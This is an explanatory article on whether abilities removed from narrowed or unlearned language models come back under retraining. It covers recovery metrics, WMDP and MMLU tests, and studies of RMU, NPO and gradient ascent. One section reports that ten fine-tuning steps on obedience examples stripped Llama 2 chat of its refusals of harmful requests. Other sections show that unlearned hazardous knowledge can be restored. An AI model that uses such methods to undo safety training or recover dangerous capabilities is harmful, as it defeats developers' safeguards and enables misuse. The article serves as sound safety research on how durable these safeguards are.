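# How easily general abilities return in narrowed versions of general AI models

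## What is a narrowed model, and what would it mean for its other abilities to come back?

A narrowed model is an AI model that a developer makes from a more general one, by a step meant to restrict what it does or can do. The more general model is called its parent model. For example, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, turned Qwen3-32B, a general language model from Alibaba, into a tool that sorts financial news headlines into 35 classes. A headline about a raised dividend goes under "capital return adjustment", one about ransomware goes under "cybersecurity incident", and headlines that fit no other class go under "other".

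The parent model can also write code and answer medical exam questions. These are off-task abilities, meaning that the parent has them but the classifier's job does not need them. Can the classifier still do these things, and if not, how much work would it take to restore the abilities?

A company that deploys a narrowed model, or a regulator that exempts it from rules for general systems, relies on the model's limits being real. Proposals like Eric Drexler's to build advanced AI out of services with bounded tasks also depend on such limits. If the missing abilities are easy to restore, the narrowed model is about as capable, and about as risky, as its parent for anyone willing to restore them.

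Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best systems in any one domain are at present general systems, and that most domain-specific models are general models with some extra training. They want narrower models because a coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge it never uses, and because a system with fewer skills may have fewer dangerous ones. But narrow skills sometimes depend on broader training. In a toy experiment, they trained small networks on a puzzle composed of four simpler puzzles. Of the 40 networks whose training data included the simpler puzzles, 27 learned the combined one. None of the 40 trained without them learned it within two billion examples. They call the task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad body of text.

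### Weights, training and adapters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are called its weights, or parameters. Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion.

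In each training step, a program runs a batch of text through the model, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous and varied body of text to produce a general model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. The glossary in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives the typical size of this set as hundreds to thousands of examples and describes the line between the two phases as a matter of convention. Both phases use the same operation, so a person who can fine-tune a model to narrow it can also fine-tune it back toward generality.

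Later training often lowers a model's performance on earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Papers typically define it only by the drop in performance, as *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) does, and do not specify what has happened to the weights behind the lost ability.

Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights at all. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the originals stay fixed. In the common form known as LoRA, a weight matrix W in the model becomes

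W + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the small dimension they share, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers and r = 32, the adapter has about 330,000 numbers against 26 million in the original, or 1.25%. Without the BA term, the parent model is back exactly as it was. A narrowing that sits wholly in a separate adapter therefore offers no resistance to someone who holds the files.

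### What each way of narrowing changes

An instruction in the prompt changes only the input. Ghita and colleagues wrote a prompt that lists the headline classes, gives an example of each and asks for only the class name. With that prompt, the unmodified Qwen3-32B works as a headline classifier. Given a medical question instead of a headline, it should return "other", even though it still has every weight that could have helped it answer the question.

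Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's weights, or adds an adapter. The training objective usually rewards only performance on the new task, so any loss of other abilities is a side effect.

Unlearning also changes weights in most of its forms, but here the loss of an ability is the goal. The developer picks a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, on which performance should hold. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe gradient ascent as the core technique. Ordinary training makes the right tokens more probable; gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. Done alone it can wreck the model, so developers minimise a sum,

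L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

in which λ sets how strongly the retain set counts. Other methods scramble the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject, or train the model to reply "I don't know".

Pruning reduces the number of weights. A developer estimates how much each component, such as a neuron or a whole layer, contributes to the wanted task, deletes the least useful ones, and usually trains the model briefly afterward to repair the damage. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A model needs memory equal to its number of parameters times the bits per weight, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains, so Qwen3-32B takes about 131 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and about 16 at 4 bits. Developers usually use both methods to make a model cheaper, and accept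 the loss of some abilities as a side effect.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as its final answers, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stresses that the probabilities are a much richer signal. If a teacher gives a headline 70% for "merger speculation" and 25% for "merger announced", the student gets information about how the classes relate that a label alone would not provide. The student's other abilities depend largely on its starting weights. A student that starts from random weights learns only what the teacher's outputs convey. Ghita and colleagues instead used pruned copies of the teacher as students, which keep some of the teacher's weights and any abilities those weights still support.

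Data filtering removes text on a subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. Strictly speaking, the filtered model has no parent model, but it can be compared with a similar model trained without the filter. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for instance, include versions pretrained on 500 billion tokens with and without a filter.

### Declining, suppressed and absent abilities

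Suppose a user asks a narrowed model which blood vessel a surgeon has damaged and gets no useful answer. The model may be declining to answer because an instruction or earlier training has made a refusal, or a class label, more probable than the answer. In that case, the same question in another form would get a good reply. The ability may instead be suppressed, meaning that the weights still largely support it but it no longer shows in the model's behaviour. Or it may be absent, so that the model would have to learn it nearly from the start. Relearning is any further training that restores an ability after narrowing. Reactivation is relearning that restores a suppressed ability with much less training than learning it anew would take.

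Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it, and they count training a model to say "I don't know" as suppression. They also review findings that many methods designed for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, where the knowledge inside the model is weaker but partly recoverable. Including this level is probably more accurate than drawing a sharp line between suppressed and absent knowledge.

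A very small network shows why the states look alike from outside. Many networks contain units that output max(0, s + b), where s is an incoming signal and b is a learned number called a bias. If s is between 0 and 1 and b is 0, the signal passes through. If training moves b to −1, the output is 0 for every such signal, and an observer who sees only the output cannot distinguish this unit from one that receives no signal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small trained network. Useful information about a target feature remained below the output unit's threshold, and restoring one saved bias partly exposed it. As the paper states, the experiment does not establish that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

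There is some evidence that larger systems also retain hidden knowledge after unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traced how much individual neurons push a model towards or away from the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Unlearning tended to create neurons that push against the answer, while the neurons that carried the knowledge kept much of their influence. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes a direct test for image classifiers and applies it to 12 unlearning methods. The experimenter finds the internal features that the original network used for a class, restores them in a middle layer of the unlearned network, and checks whether it recognises the class again. If it does, the later layers can still use those features. This is weaker evidence that the unlearned network would produce the features unaided, because the experimenter supplied them.

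One failed question fits all three states, and only further interventions separate them. In idealised form the pattern is as follows.

| State of the ability | Plain question | Same question, reworded or with worked examples | Short retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines | Fails | Often succeeds | Succeeds |
| Suppressed | Fails | Mostly fails | Largely succeeds |
| Absent | Fails | Fails | Fails, or succeeds only in part |

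It can be hard to tell whether a narrowed model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. A reworded prompt can fail because nobody found the right wording, and retraining can succeed because the new data taught the ability from scratch. Ren and colleagues define the formal goal of unlearning as bringing the model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set. But two models can agree on every output a tester samples and still differ in how much training would bring the knowledge back.

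### MMLU and WMDP

MMLU, one of two benchmarks that recur in experiments on narrowed models, is a test of general knowledge introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. In one medical question, a patient has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify the damaged vessel that explains it. Guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%.

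The scoring compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer. A narrowed model that would normally write a refusal can still get a score this way, so a fall to chance (25%) suggests more than refusal, although it could also mean that the model can no longer handle the multiple-choice format. A score far below 25% would be odd if the ability were absent, because a model needs some information about which answer is right to avoid it consistently.

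WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 four-option questions, which experts wrote on topics that lead to, border on or form part of hazardous knowledge. The researchers removed sensitive material so that publishing the test would not spread dangerous information. Later work often uses a smaller set, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists as about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing on the 408 chemistry questions gives a score between about 21% and 29% in 19 cases out of 20, so small differences in chemistry scores mean little.

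Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that hasn't been narrowed, but weaker after unlearning, because unlearning is designed to lower that score. Li and colleagues also tested their own unlearning method, which they call CUT and later papers call RMU, by training simple classifiers on the model's activations and trying adversarial prompts. They reported that neither recovered the knowledge, but these checks did not include retraining the model.

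MMLU gives a partial answer about the headline classifier. The parent model scores 83.61, and it still scored about 82 after Ghita and colleagues trained it on headlines without removing any weights, so it kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Versions cut to 16% of the original size scored close to 25, but that score alone cannot show whether the knowledge is suppressed or absent. MMLU also never requires a model to write a program, so the question about code remains open at either size.

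## How is the cost of recovery measured?

Retraining can help determine whether the most heavily pruned headline classifiers still have hidden general knowledge. An experimenter measures how much of the lost score returns and how much training that takes.

### Recovery fraction and relative cost

The recovery fraction is the share of the lost score that comes back:

recovery fraction = (score after retraining − narrowed score) / (original score − narrowed score)

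The relearning cost is the least training, in tokens, steps or operations, that brings the narrowed model to a stated score. This figure means little alone, since 200 steps may be very few for one subject and plenty for another. Dividing it by the cost for a model that never had the material in its training data gives the relative cost:

relative cost = relearning cost of the narrowed model / relearning cost of the reference model

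In a hypothetical example, a general model answers 70% of questions in a subject correctly. Narrowing lowers this to 30%, and 200 steps of retraining raise it to 62%. The recovery fraction is (62 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.80. If a reference model needs 20,000 steps of the same training to reach 62%, the relative cost is 200 / 20,000 = 1%, and the narrowed model's weights very probably still supported most of the ability before retraining. If the reference model needed only 250 steps, the relative cost would be 80%, and the same recovery would be weak evidence that any of the ability had survived narrowing.

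The ratio has a precursor in unlearning research, the Anamnesis Index. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the index as counting the epochs (full passes through the training data) until a model comes within a chosen margin of the original accuracy. Values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and values far below 1 indicate that information remains.

### Controls

A reference model is necessary because retraining can teach a model something it never knew. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in image classifiers. Networks trained on nine of the ten classes in a set of small pictures recognised none of the pictures in the missing class. They recognised 66% on average after one recovery procedure, and 12% after another. An unlearned network that reached 66% under the first procedure would therefore have done no better than a network that had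 never learned the class.

Researchers rarely have a reference model trained without the material to be forgotten, because retraining a large language model from scratch is computationally infeasible, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes. Many avoid this problem by using invented facts. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then makes it unlearn some of them. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, serves as the reference.

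In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used this design with a Llama model of about one billion parameters. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the prompt must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. They then retrained each model on data that included the forgotten authors. The reference model reached an extraction strength of 0.365 after ten epochs. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles the activations on the unwanted subject, reached 0.461 after one epoch. At a threshold of 0.365, its relative cost was therefore at most 10%. For NPO, which trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, the figures imply a relative cost between 30% and 50%.

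Recovery tests on invented facts may be a poor guide to how easily a model recovers knowledge from pretraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that two of their three unlearning methods resisted recovery much better on facts the model had learned in fine-tuning than on facts it had learned in pretraining.

Another control is to correct for guessing, which gives an average score of 25% on four-option questions. The recovery fraction mostly does this by subtracting the narrowed model's score, but it fails when that score is below chance. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score from 70% to 10%, and retraining raises it to 25%. The formula gives a recovery fraction of 0.25, although the model is only guessing. Using 25% as the floor gives 0.

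Ratios of raw scores always need to be corrected for chance. Deeb and Roger report a "recovery rate", which is the accuracy of the retrained narrowed model divided by the accuracy of the parent after the same retraining. If the parent scored 70% and guessing scored 25%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36%. With the same parent, a rate of 88%, roughly the lowest they found for pretrained knowledge, would fall to 81% after subtracting chance from both scores.

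Retraining the parent as well makes the comparison fairer, because retraining on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's handling of the format and raise its score even if it has lost no abilities. If the same 200 steps raised the parent's score in the invented example from 70% to 74%, the recovery fraction would be (62 − 30) / (74 − 30), or 0.73 instead of 0.80.

### Testing on held-out facts

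A rising score is hard to interpret if the retraining data contain the answers. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. If the model recovers the held-out answers, they must have remained in its weights, because the retraining data could not have supplied them. The test works when unlearning has hidden all the facts in a similar way, so that retraining on some of them also restores the others.

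A low score on the held-out facts is less informative than a high one. As Deeb and Roger point out, a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, and retraining on some facts would then leave the others hidden. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

The held-out facts must be independent of the retraining facts, and experimenters can check this with a model that never knew either. Deeb and Roger did so with randomly generated names and birth years, and the best score after retraining was 31.2%, a little above chance. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned the TOFU benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on between 100 and 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and had never learned the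 answers, but its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly, which they attribute to spurious correlations in the questions.

Prompts can leak test answers too. Feng and colleagues calculate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the answers behind a 55% score on WMDP's biology questions. This shows only that the prompt could hold those answers. An optimiser given fewer than ten questions has no direct access to the other answers, unless the model it works with supplies them.

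### Searching for an effective retraining run

We learn little about a model from a failed recovery attempt if the attempt was weak. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, while keeping the data and the single epoch of training fixed. The table gives extraction strength for the RMU model and the reference model.

| Learning rate | RMU model | Reference model |
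|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.103 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.135 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.109 |

At the lowest learning rate, the RMU model looks almost perfectly resistant, but at double that rate it no longer does. At the highest rate it looks resistant again, but only because the training damages the whole model. The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into weight changes. At the highest rate, plain gradient descent left the RMU model at 0.035, while Adagrad brought it to 0.597.

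Deeb and Roger try six learning rates for six epochs each and keep the best result. A thorough search should also vary the form of the data, since Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when they have the same format as the unlearning data. Taking the best of many runs inflates the result slightly through luck, so the reference model should get the same search as the narrowed one. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error of their scores at up to about 5.5 percentage points.

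### Why a broken model can look resistant

To answer a medical question, a model needs the relevant fact and the general abilities to parse the question and follow the answer format. If narrowing has badly damaged those abilities, the score stays near chance whether or not the model retains the fact, and a short retraining on medical text may not repair them.

Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to make their small Llama model forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. This lowered its general usefulness score to 0.000 and its extraction strength to 0.033, below the reference model's. They then trained it for one epoch on only the authors it was meant to remember. Usefulness returned to 0.596 and extraction strength rose to 0.392, compared with 0.059 for the reference model after the same training. The model had retained a good deal of information about the forgotten authors, which the general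 damage had hidden. Retraining on the forgotten authors alone raised extraction strength to just 0.104, so someone who tested recovery only this way would have thought the unlearning far more durable.

A model can also show no recovery because it lost nothing to begin with. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and retraining lowered it further to 53.5%. Judged only by the change during retraining, this model would seem to resist recovery better than most unlearned models.

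General damage to a model can make recovery look faster than it is. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) retrained models on five forgotten samples. A model that had been through the unlearning method SCRUB regained the forgotten material within four or five epochs, but its accuracy on everything else was 0%. A classifier that gave the forgotten label to every input would get the same scores. The results for two other methods, SSD and POUR-D, are better evidence that knowledge survived, because their models reached 90% accuracy sooner than the retrained reference models and kept their other abilities.

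### TRIAGE

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for general damage in the weights themselves. For a collection of texts, they estimate how sensitive the model's prediction error is to a small change in each weight, square this sensitivity and average it over the texts. This gives one long list of numbers before unlearning, F, and another afterward, F′. Their measure, the CoFi shift, is the relative distance between the two:

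CoFi shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

The shift is computed for texts on the forgotten subject, related material that the model should keep, and Wikipedia text. A large shift on the forgotten subject with a small one on Wikipedia indicates a fairly targeted change. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 7.05%, 6.04% and 0.24%, respectively. For gradient ascent, they were 4.17%, 6.86% and 15.26%, so the Wikipedia text was affected most.

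Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained 11 unlearned versions of this model under identical settings, for five epochs on 50 documents from the forget set. The scores of three versions hardly changed in either unlearning or retraining. Their recovery fractions would be meaningless because they would involve dividing by almost zero, so the table shows only the other eight. The forget score is the average of WMDP biology and cybersecurity, on which the parent model scored 57.0%. The general score comes from MMLU subjects outside those fields, on which the parent scored 65.7%. The recovery fractions are calculated from the published accuracies.

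| Unlearning method | General score after unlearning | Forget score after unlearning | Forget score after retraining | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.7% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 0.99 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 61.4% | 26.3% | 56.5% | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 60.8% | 38.8% | 56.1% | 0.95 |
| NPO | 62.9% | 40.3% | 56.2% | 0.95 |
| DPO | 64.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% | 1.10 |
| LoKU+FILA | 25.3% | 23.5% | 24.6% | 0.03 |
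| Gradient difference | 24.0% | 25.7% | 25.8% | below 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.00 |

Ataee and Triantafillou report recovery as the gain in accuracy, which was 0.27 for RMU and 0.30 for Adaptive-RMU. Both models regained nearly everything they had lost, though these figures could be misread as a recovery of less than a third. DPO's gain was only 0.06 because DPO had lowered the score by only five points, all of which came back, so the small gain doesn't show strong resistance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same objection to raw gains, and therefore also compares methods at points in training where their forget scores are nearly equal.

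One of TRIAGE's main results is a rank correlation of 0.65 between the CoFi shift on the forgotten subject and the gain from retraining. Five of the models recovered almost completely, so their gains mainly reflect how far their scores had fallen. The correlation may show that larger shifts go with larger initial losses, but it provides little evidence about which losses are hard to reverse.

The CoFi shift on general text is more useful, as a warning about the last three rows. The models in those rows recovered almost nothing, but their general scores were also near chance, so the small recovery isn't evidence that the hazardous knowledge was gone. Ataee and Triantafillou used only one retraining setting, and a broader one might have repaired the models. Even with that setting, a collapsed gradient-ascent version of another model, Zephyr-7B, gained 0.17.

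### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Two measures can also give very different results for the same model after DPO. Perplexity rises as a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next in a text. After DPO, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on the forgotten material was about 10³¹ times higher, which would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but its score on the biology questions had fallen only from 69.8% to 64.1%. DPO may have made the text extremely improbable while leaving the ranking of the letters A to D mostly unchanged. Loss and question scores also conflict for some models pretrained on filtered data.

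Results on a multiple-choice test can depend on how the answers are scored. A tester can take the most probable letter, compare the probabilities of the four answer texts, or let the model write freely. Feng and colleagues placed an optimised prompt before WMDP's biology questions and got 53.9% by letter, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Similarly, after retraining, the unlearned models tended to return to the parent's level when scored by letter but not when scored by answer text, with the largest shortfall for NPO.

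In an older example, researchers made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the gap between this model and its parent was smaller on a trivia test than on the original measure, which it argues may have favoured the unlearning method.

The right test depends on what the narrowed model must not do. A person who wants instructions needs the model to write them, so recovering only the ability to pick the right letter on multiple-choice questions overstates the practical risk. It can still be evidence that the weights kept the knowledge, provided the retraining data or prompt did not supply the answers. Feng and colleagues recommend testing every unlearned model in several formats, and they would not call a model unlearned if it can still produce the information it was meant to forget in any of them.

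## Do abilities lost in fine-tuning return quickly?

The headline classifier that kept all its weights has little to recover, since it scored about 82 on MMLU, compared with 83.61 for its parent model. Other models lose almost all their ability to do an old task within a few hundred steps of training on a new one. In most of the experiments that tested recovery, the lost ability came back after brief retraining, or even while training on the new task continued. But some abilities came back only slightly faster than a model starting without them could learn them, and long fine-tuning can do damage that is harder to undo.

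### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, worked mainly with models so simple that they knew what each one could do before fine-tuning. They needed a definition of a capability that doesn't depend on the model's final output. They split each input x into a part that names the task, such as "count the a's", and a part x_d that holds the data, such as a string of letters. A model M has the capability to compute a function f if, for every input in a stated range, there is some layer l at which

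Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

Read_l is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations at layer l whose weights the experimenter trains separately. The stated range matters because a circuit built to add 8-bit numbers gives wrong answers for larger numbers. Under this definition, a model that still computes the count in a middle layer has the capability even if its later layers turn the count into something else.

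Jain and colleagues made some of their models with Tracr, a software library that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), so they knew exactly how those models worked. They trained the others, which had about three million weights, on strings generated at random from a formal grammar. Special tokens before each string specified a task, such as counting a letter or finding its position.

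In the main experiment, a model that could count a's received fine-tuning to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's. The string "a c b a b b c", for example, has two a's and three b's. A model that counts a's can get the right answer without counting b's at all:

count of b = count of a + 1 = 2 + 1 = 3

The shortcut fails on "c b b a b b", which has one a and four b's. It gives 2 instead of 4.

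Fine-tuning leaves the old function f in place and adds a small transformation g, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, so the model outputs g(f(x_d)). The model still counts a's internally, even though it seems to have exchanged that ability for another.

They found the wrapper by deleting neurons. In models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons improved the count of a's and worsened the count of b's. This worked when the learning rate for fine-tuning was one hundredth of the pretraining rate. In most of the models, linear readouts could still recover the number of a's from the middle layers. In the compiled models, which make it easy to see which letters feed into the count, the a's usually remained the main input after fine-tuning on b's.

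### Reverse fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count a's again, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. As a control, they trained a model to count a's after it had learned to count b's in pretraining. The control already knew how to count, so faster recovery in the other models should reflect what they had kept of the original task. The relative amounts of training in the table are calculated from the published iteration counts.

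| Model before retraining | Iterations until it counts a's well | Approximate relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Had often counted b's in pretraining (10% or 30% of counting examples) | 100 to 1,000 | 2% to 22% |
| Had rarely counted b's in pretraining (0.1%) | 3,000 | 67% |
| Control | 4,500 | 100% |

The percentages are rough because the control needed 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy, while the figures in the first row show when the models started to do well. The control also needed the higher of the two learning rates to do so.

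The first row fits the idea of reactivation well. The second supports it less, since relearning the task took two thirds as much training as learning it from the control's starting point. Yet deleting a few neurons in these same models had uncovered the old count. Retraining can therefore be a fairly slow way to restore an ability that a precise edit would restore at once, and slow relearning doesn't prove that the ability was absent.

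The same researchers also tested small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained models on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, some with a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing twists, and finally retrained them to write twists again. The control had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. A separate classifier judged what share of the generated stories had one. These are the results for the higher learning rate:

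| Model | Before retraining | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists filtered out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row gives the fairest comparison because that model started at the same level as the control. It reached 56% within 30 iterations, while the control was still at 44% after 300. The model therefore needed less than 10% of the iterations the control would need to reach 56%.

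These percentages are noisy. One model's score went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%, and almost all the figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small number of stories. The models' prediction error is probably more reliable evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that the controls never reached.

### Training on random answers

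The story models learned to avoid twists mostly by training on stories without them. A more aggressive approach is to train a model on wrong answers to the task it should lose. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas did this in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), using the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 and 21 multiple-choice tasks. They reduced every question to two options, fine-tuned the model on correct answers, and then kept training it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. If the model has lost the ability, its accuracy on new questions should fall to 50%.

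They report a forget ratio, which is the share of the above-chance accuracy that random training removes:

forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50%)

A fall from 95% to 55% gives a ratio of 0.89, while a fall from 56% to 55% gives a ratio of 0.17.

The ratio varied widely between tasks. After training on random answers to entailment questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, the model also answered new entailment questions almost at random. Training on random answers to questions about science or physical common sense changed the model's answers to those questions, but it remained accurate on new ones, even very similar ones. In some cases the loss appeared in a different task. Models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess on entailment.

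These differences remained with more data, since 100 and 1,000 examples gave similar results. Task difficulty didn't explain them either, since performance on an easy set of science questions survived better than performance on a hard set. Variation in the model's activations across a task's questions was a somewhat better predictor, and tasks with more variation were harder to remove. It is unclear whether the model's initial confidence was a predictor, because Zhang and colleagues call it a weak one in their abstract but say in their conclusion that it wasn't one.

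They next trained linear probes, the same kind of readout Jain and colleagues used, to tell correct from incorrect answers using activations near the end of the network. The probes did about as well after random training as before it, even on tasks where the model's accuracy had fallen to chance. The later layers had stopped using information that was still available to them. A probe trained on correct answers can learn part of the task, so this result alone doesn't establish that the model could easily regain the skill.

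Another part of the study suggests that lost abilities could return quickly. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models on correct answers to compare the order in which they learned and forgot questions. They had to choose a different learning rate to keep the models from learning all the examples in a single epoch. But they didn't compare these models with ones that had never had the abilities, so we don't know whether relearning was faster than learning for the first time.

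### Lost alignment and lost knowledge

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They call it spurious forgetting when performance drops but the knowledge remains. Their formal test, like Deeb and Roger's, is to retrain the model on data that share no facts with the old task and see whether performance returns.

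In their most striking case, Llama 2's chat version initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten training steps on ten examples of unconditional obedience, none of them explicitly toxic, it failed to refuse 99.8% of the requests. The researchers then trained it for another ten epochs on ten refusals the original model had written, and that share fell to 0.8%.

The first half of the experiment indicates that the model could still answer harmful requests after safety training. The second half is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model with no safety training might also learn from ten examples. The test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

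Zheng and colleagues also trained the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on eight tasks in sequence. The table tracks its scores on two of them: judging the tone of statements about monetary policy and answering school science questions.

| Most recent training task | Financial tone | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial tone | 71.3% | |
| Meeting summaries | 29.8% | |
| Python code | 37.1% | |
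| Science questions | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Arithmetic, first set | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| Arithmetic, second set | 66.6% | 22.4% |
| Text simplification | 56.4% | 23.9% |

The score for financial tone fell to zero and then rebounded after training on arithmetic, which could hardly have taught the model anything about monetary policy. Guessing among a few labels would score above zero, so the model had most likely stopped answering in the expected format. The score for science questions also fell but didn't rebound during the later tasks. The model may have lost some of that ability, or the later tasks may have been the wrong kind of training to bring it back.

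To separate these possibilities, Zheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test with invented people. They first trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer six questions about each of 50,000 of them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

The researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% for the copy taken at the end, after 62,500 steps, so almost all the old facts had survived.

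This is weaker evidence that the recovery took little training, because the model trained once on half of the old questions, or about 150,000. The refusal experiment used only ten examples, but it had no comparable way to rule out new learning.

### When the damage lasts

A single training run can make a model lose access to its old facts and also erase some of them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a small Transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, group A's answers came from one half of the possible values and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people, without showing it groups A or B again.

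When the new people's answers came only from group B's half, recall of group A collapsed. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start, without a collapse.

In the first case, every new example pushes the model toward the same half of the answers. This shifts its internal states for all the old facts in a common direction, so the model ranks cities from group B's half above the correct cities for group A. The differences between the old facts mostly remain, and training reverses the shift once the model has learned the new facts individually. But learning each new fact also slightly disturbs individual old facts, and these disturbances add up. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common change from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the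 slow decline remained.

They repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, using real facts that it already knew. Fine-tuning on invented people with randomly assigned attributes produced the same collapse, partial recovery and slow decline. Fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers produced a decline that continued even after the model had learned every new fact.

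Most of the apparent loss in the second result was reversible. When Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, most of the old facts returned. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. An ability can therefore stay hidden throughout the new training and still be mostly present in the weights. They suggest that the two runs differed because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful, but they caution that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

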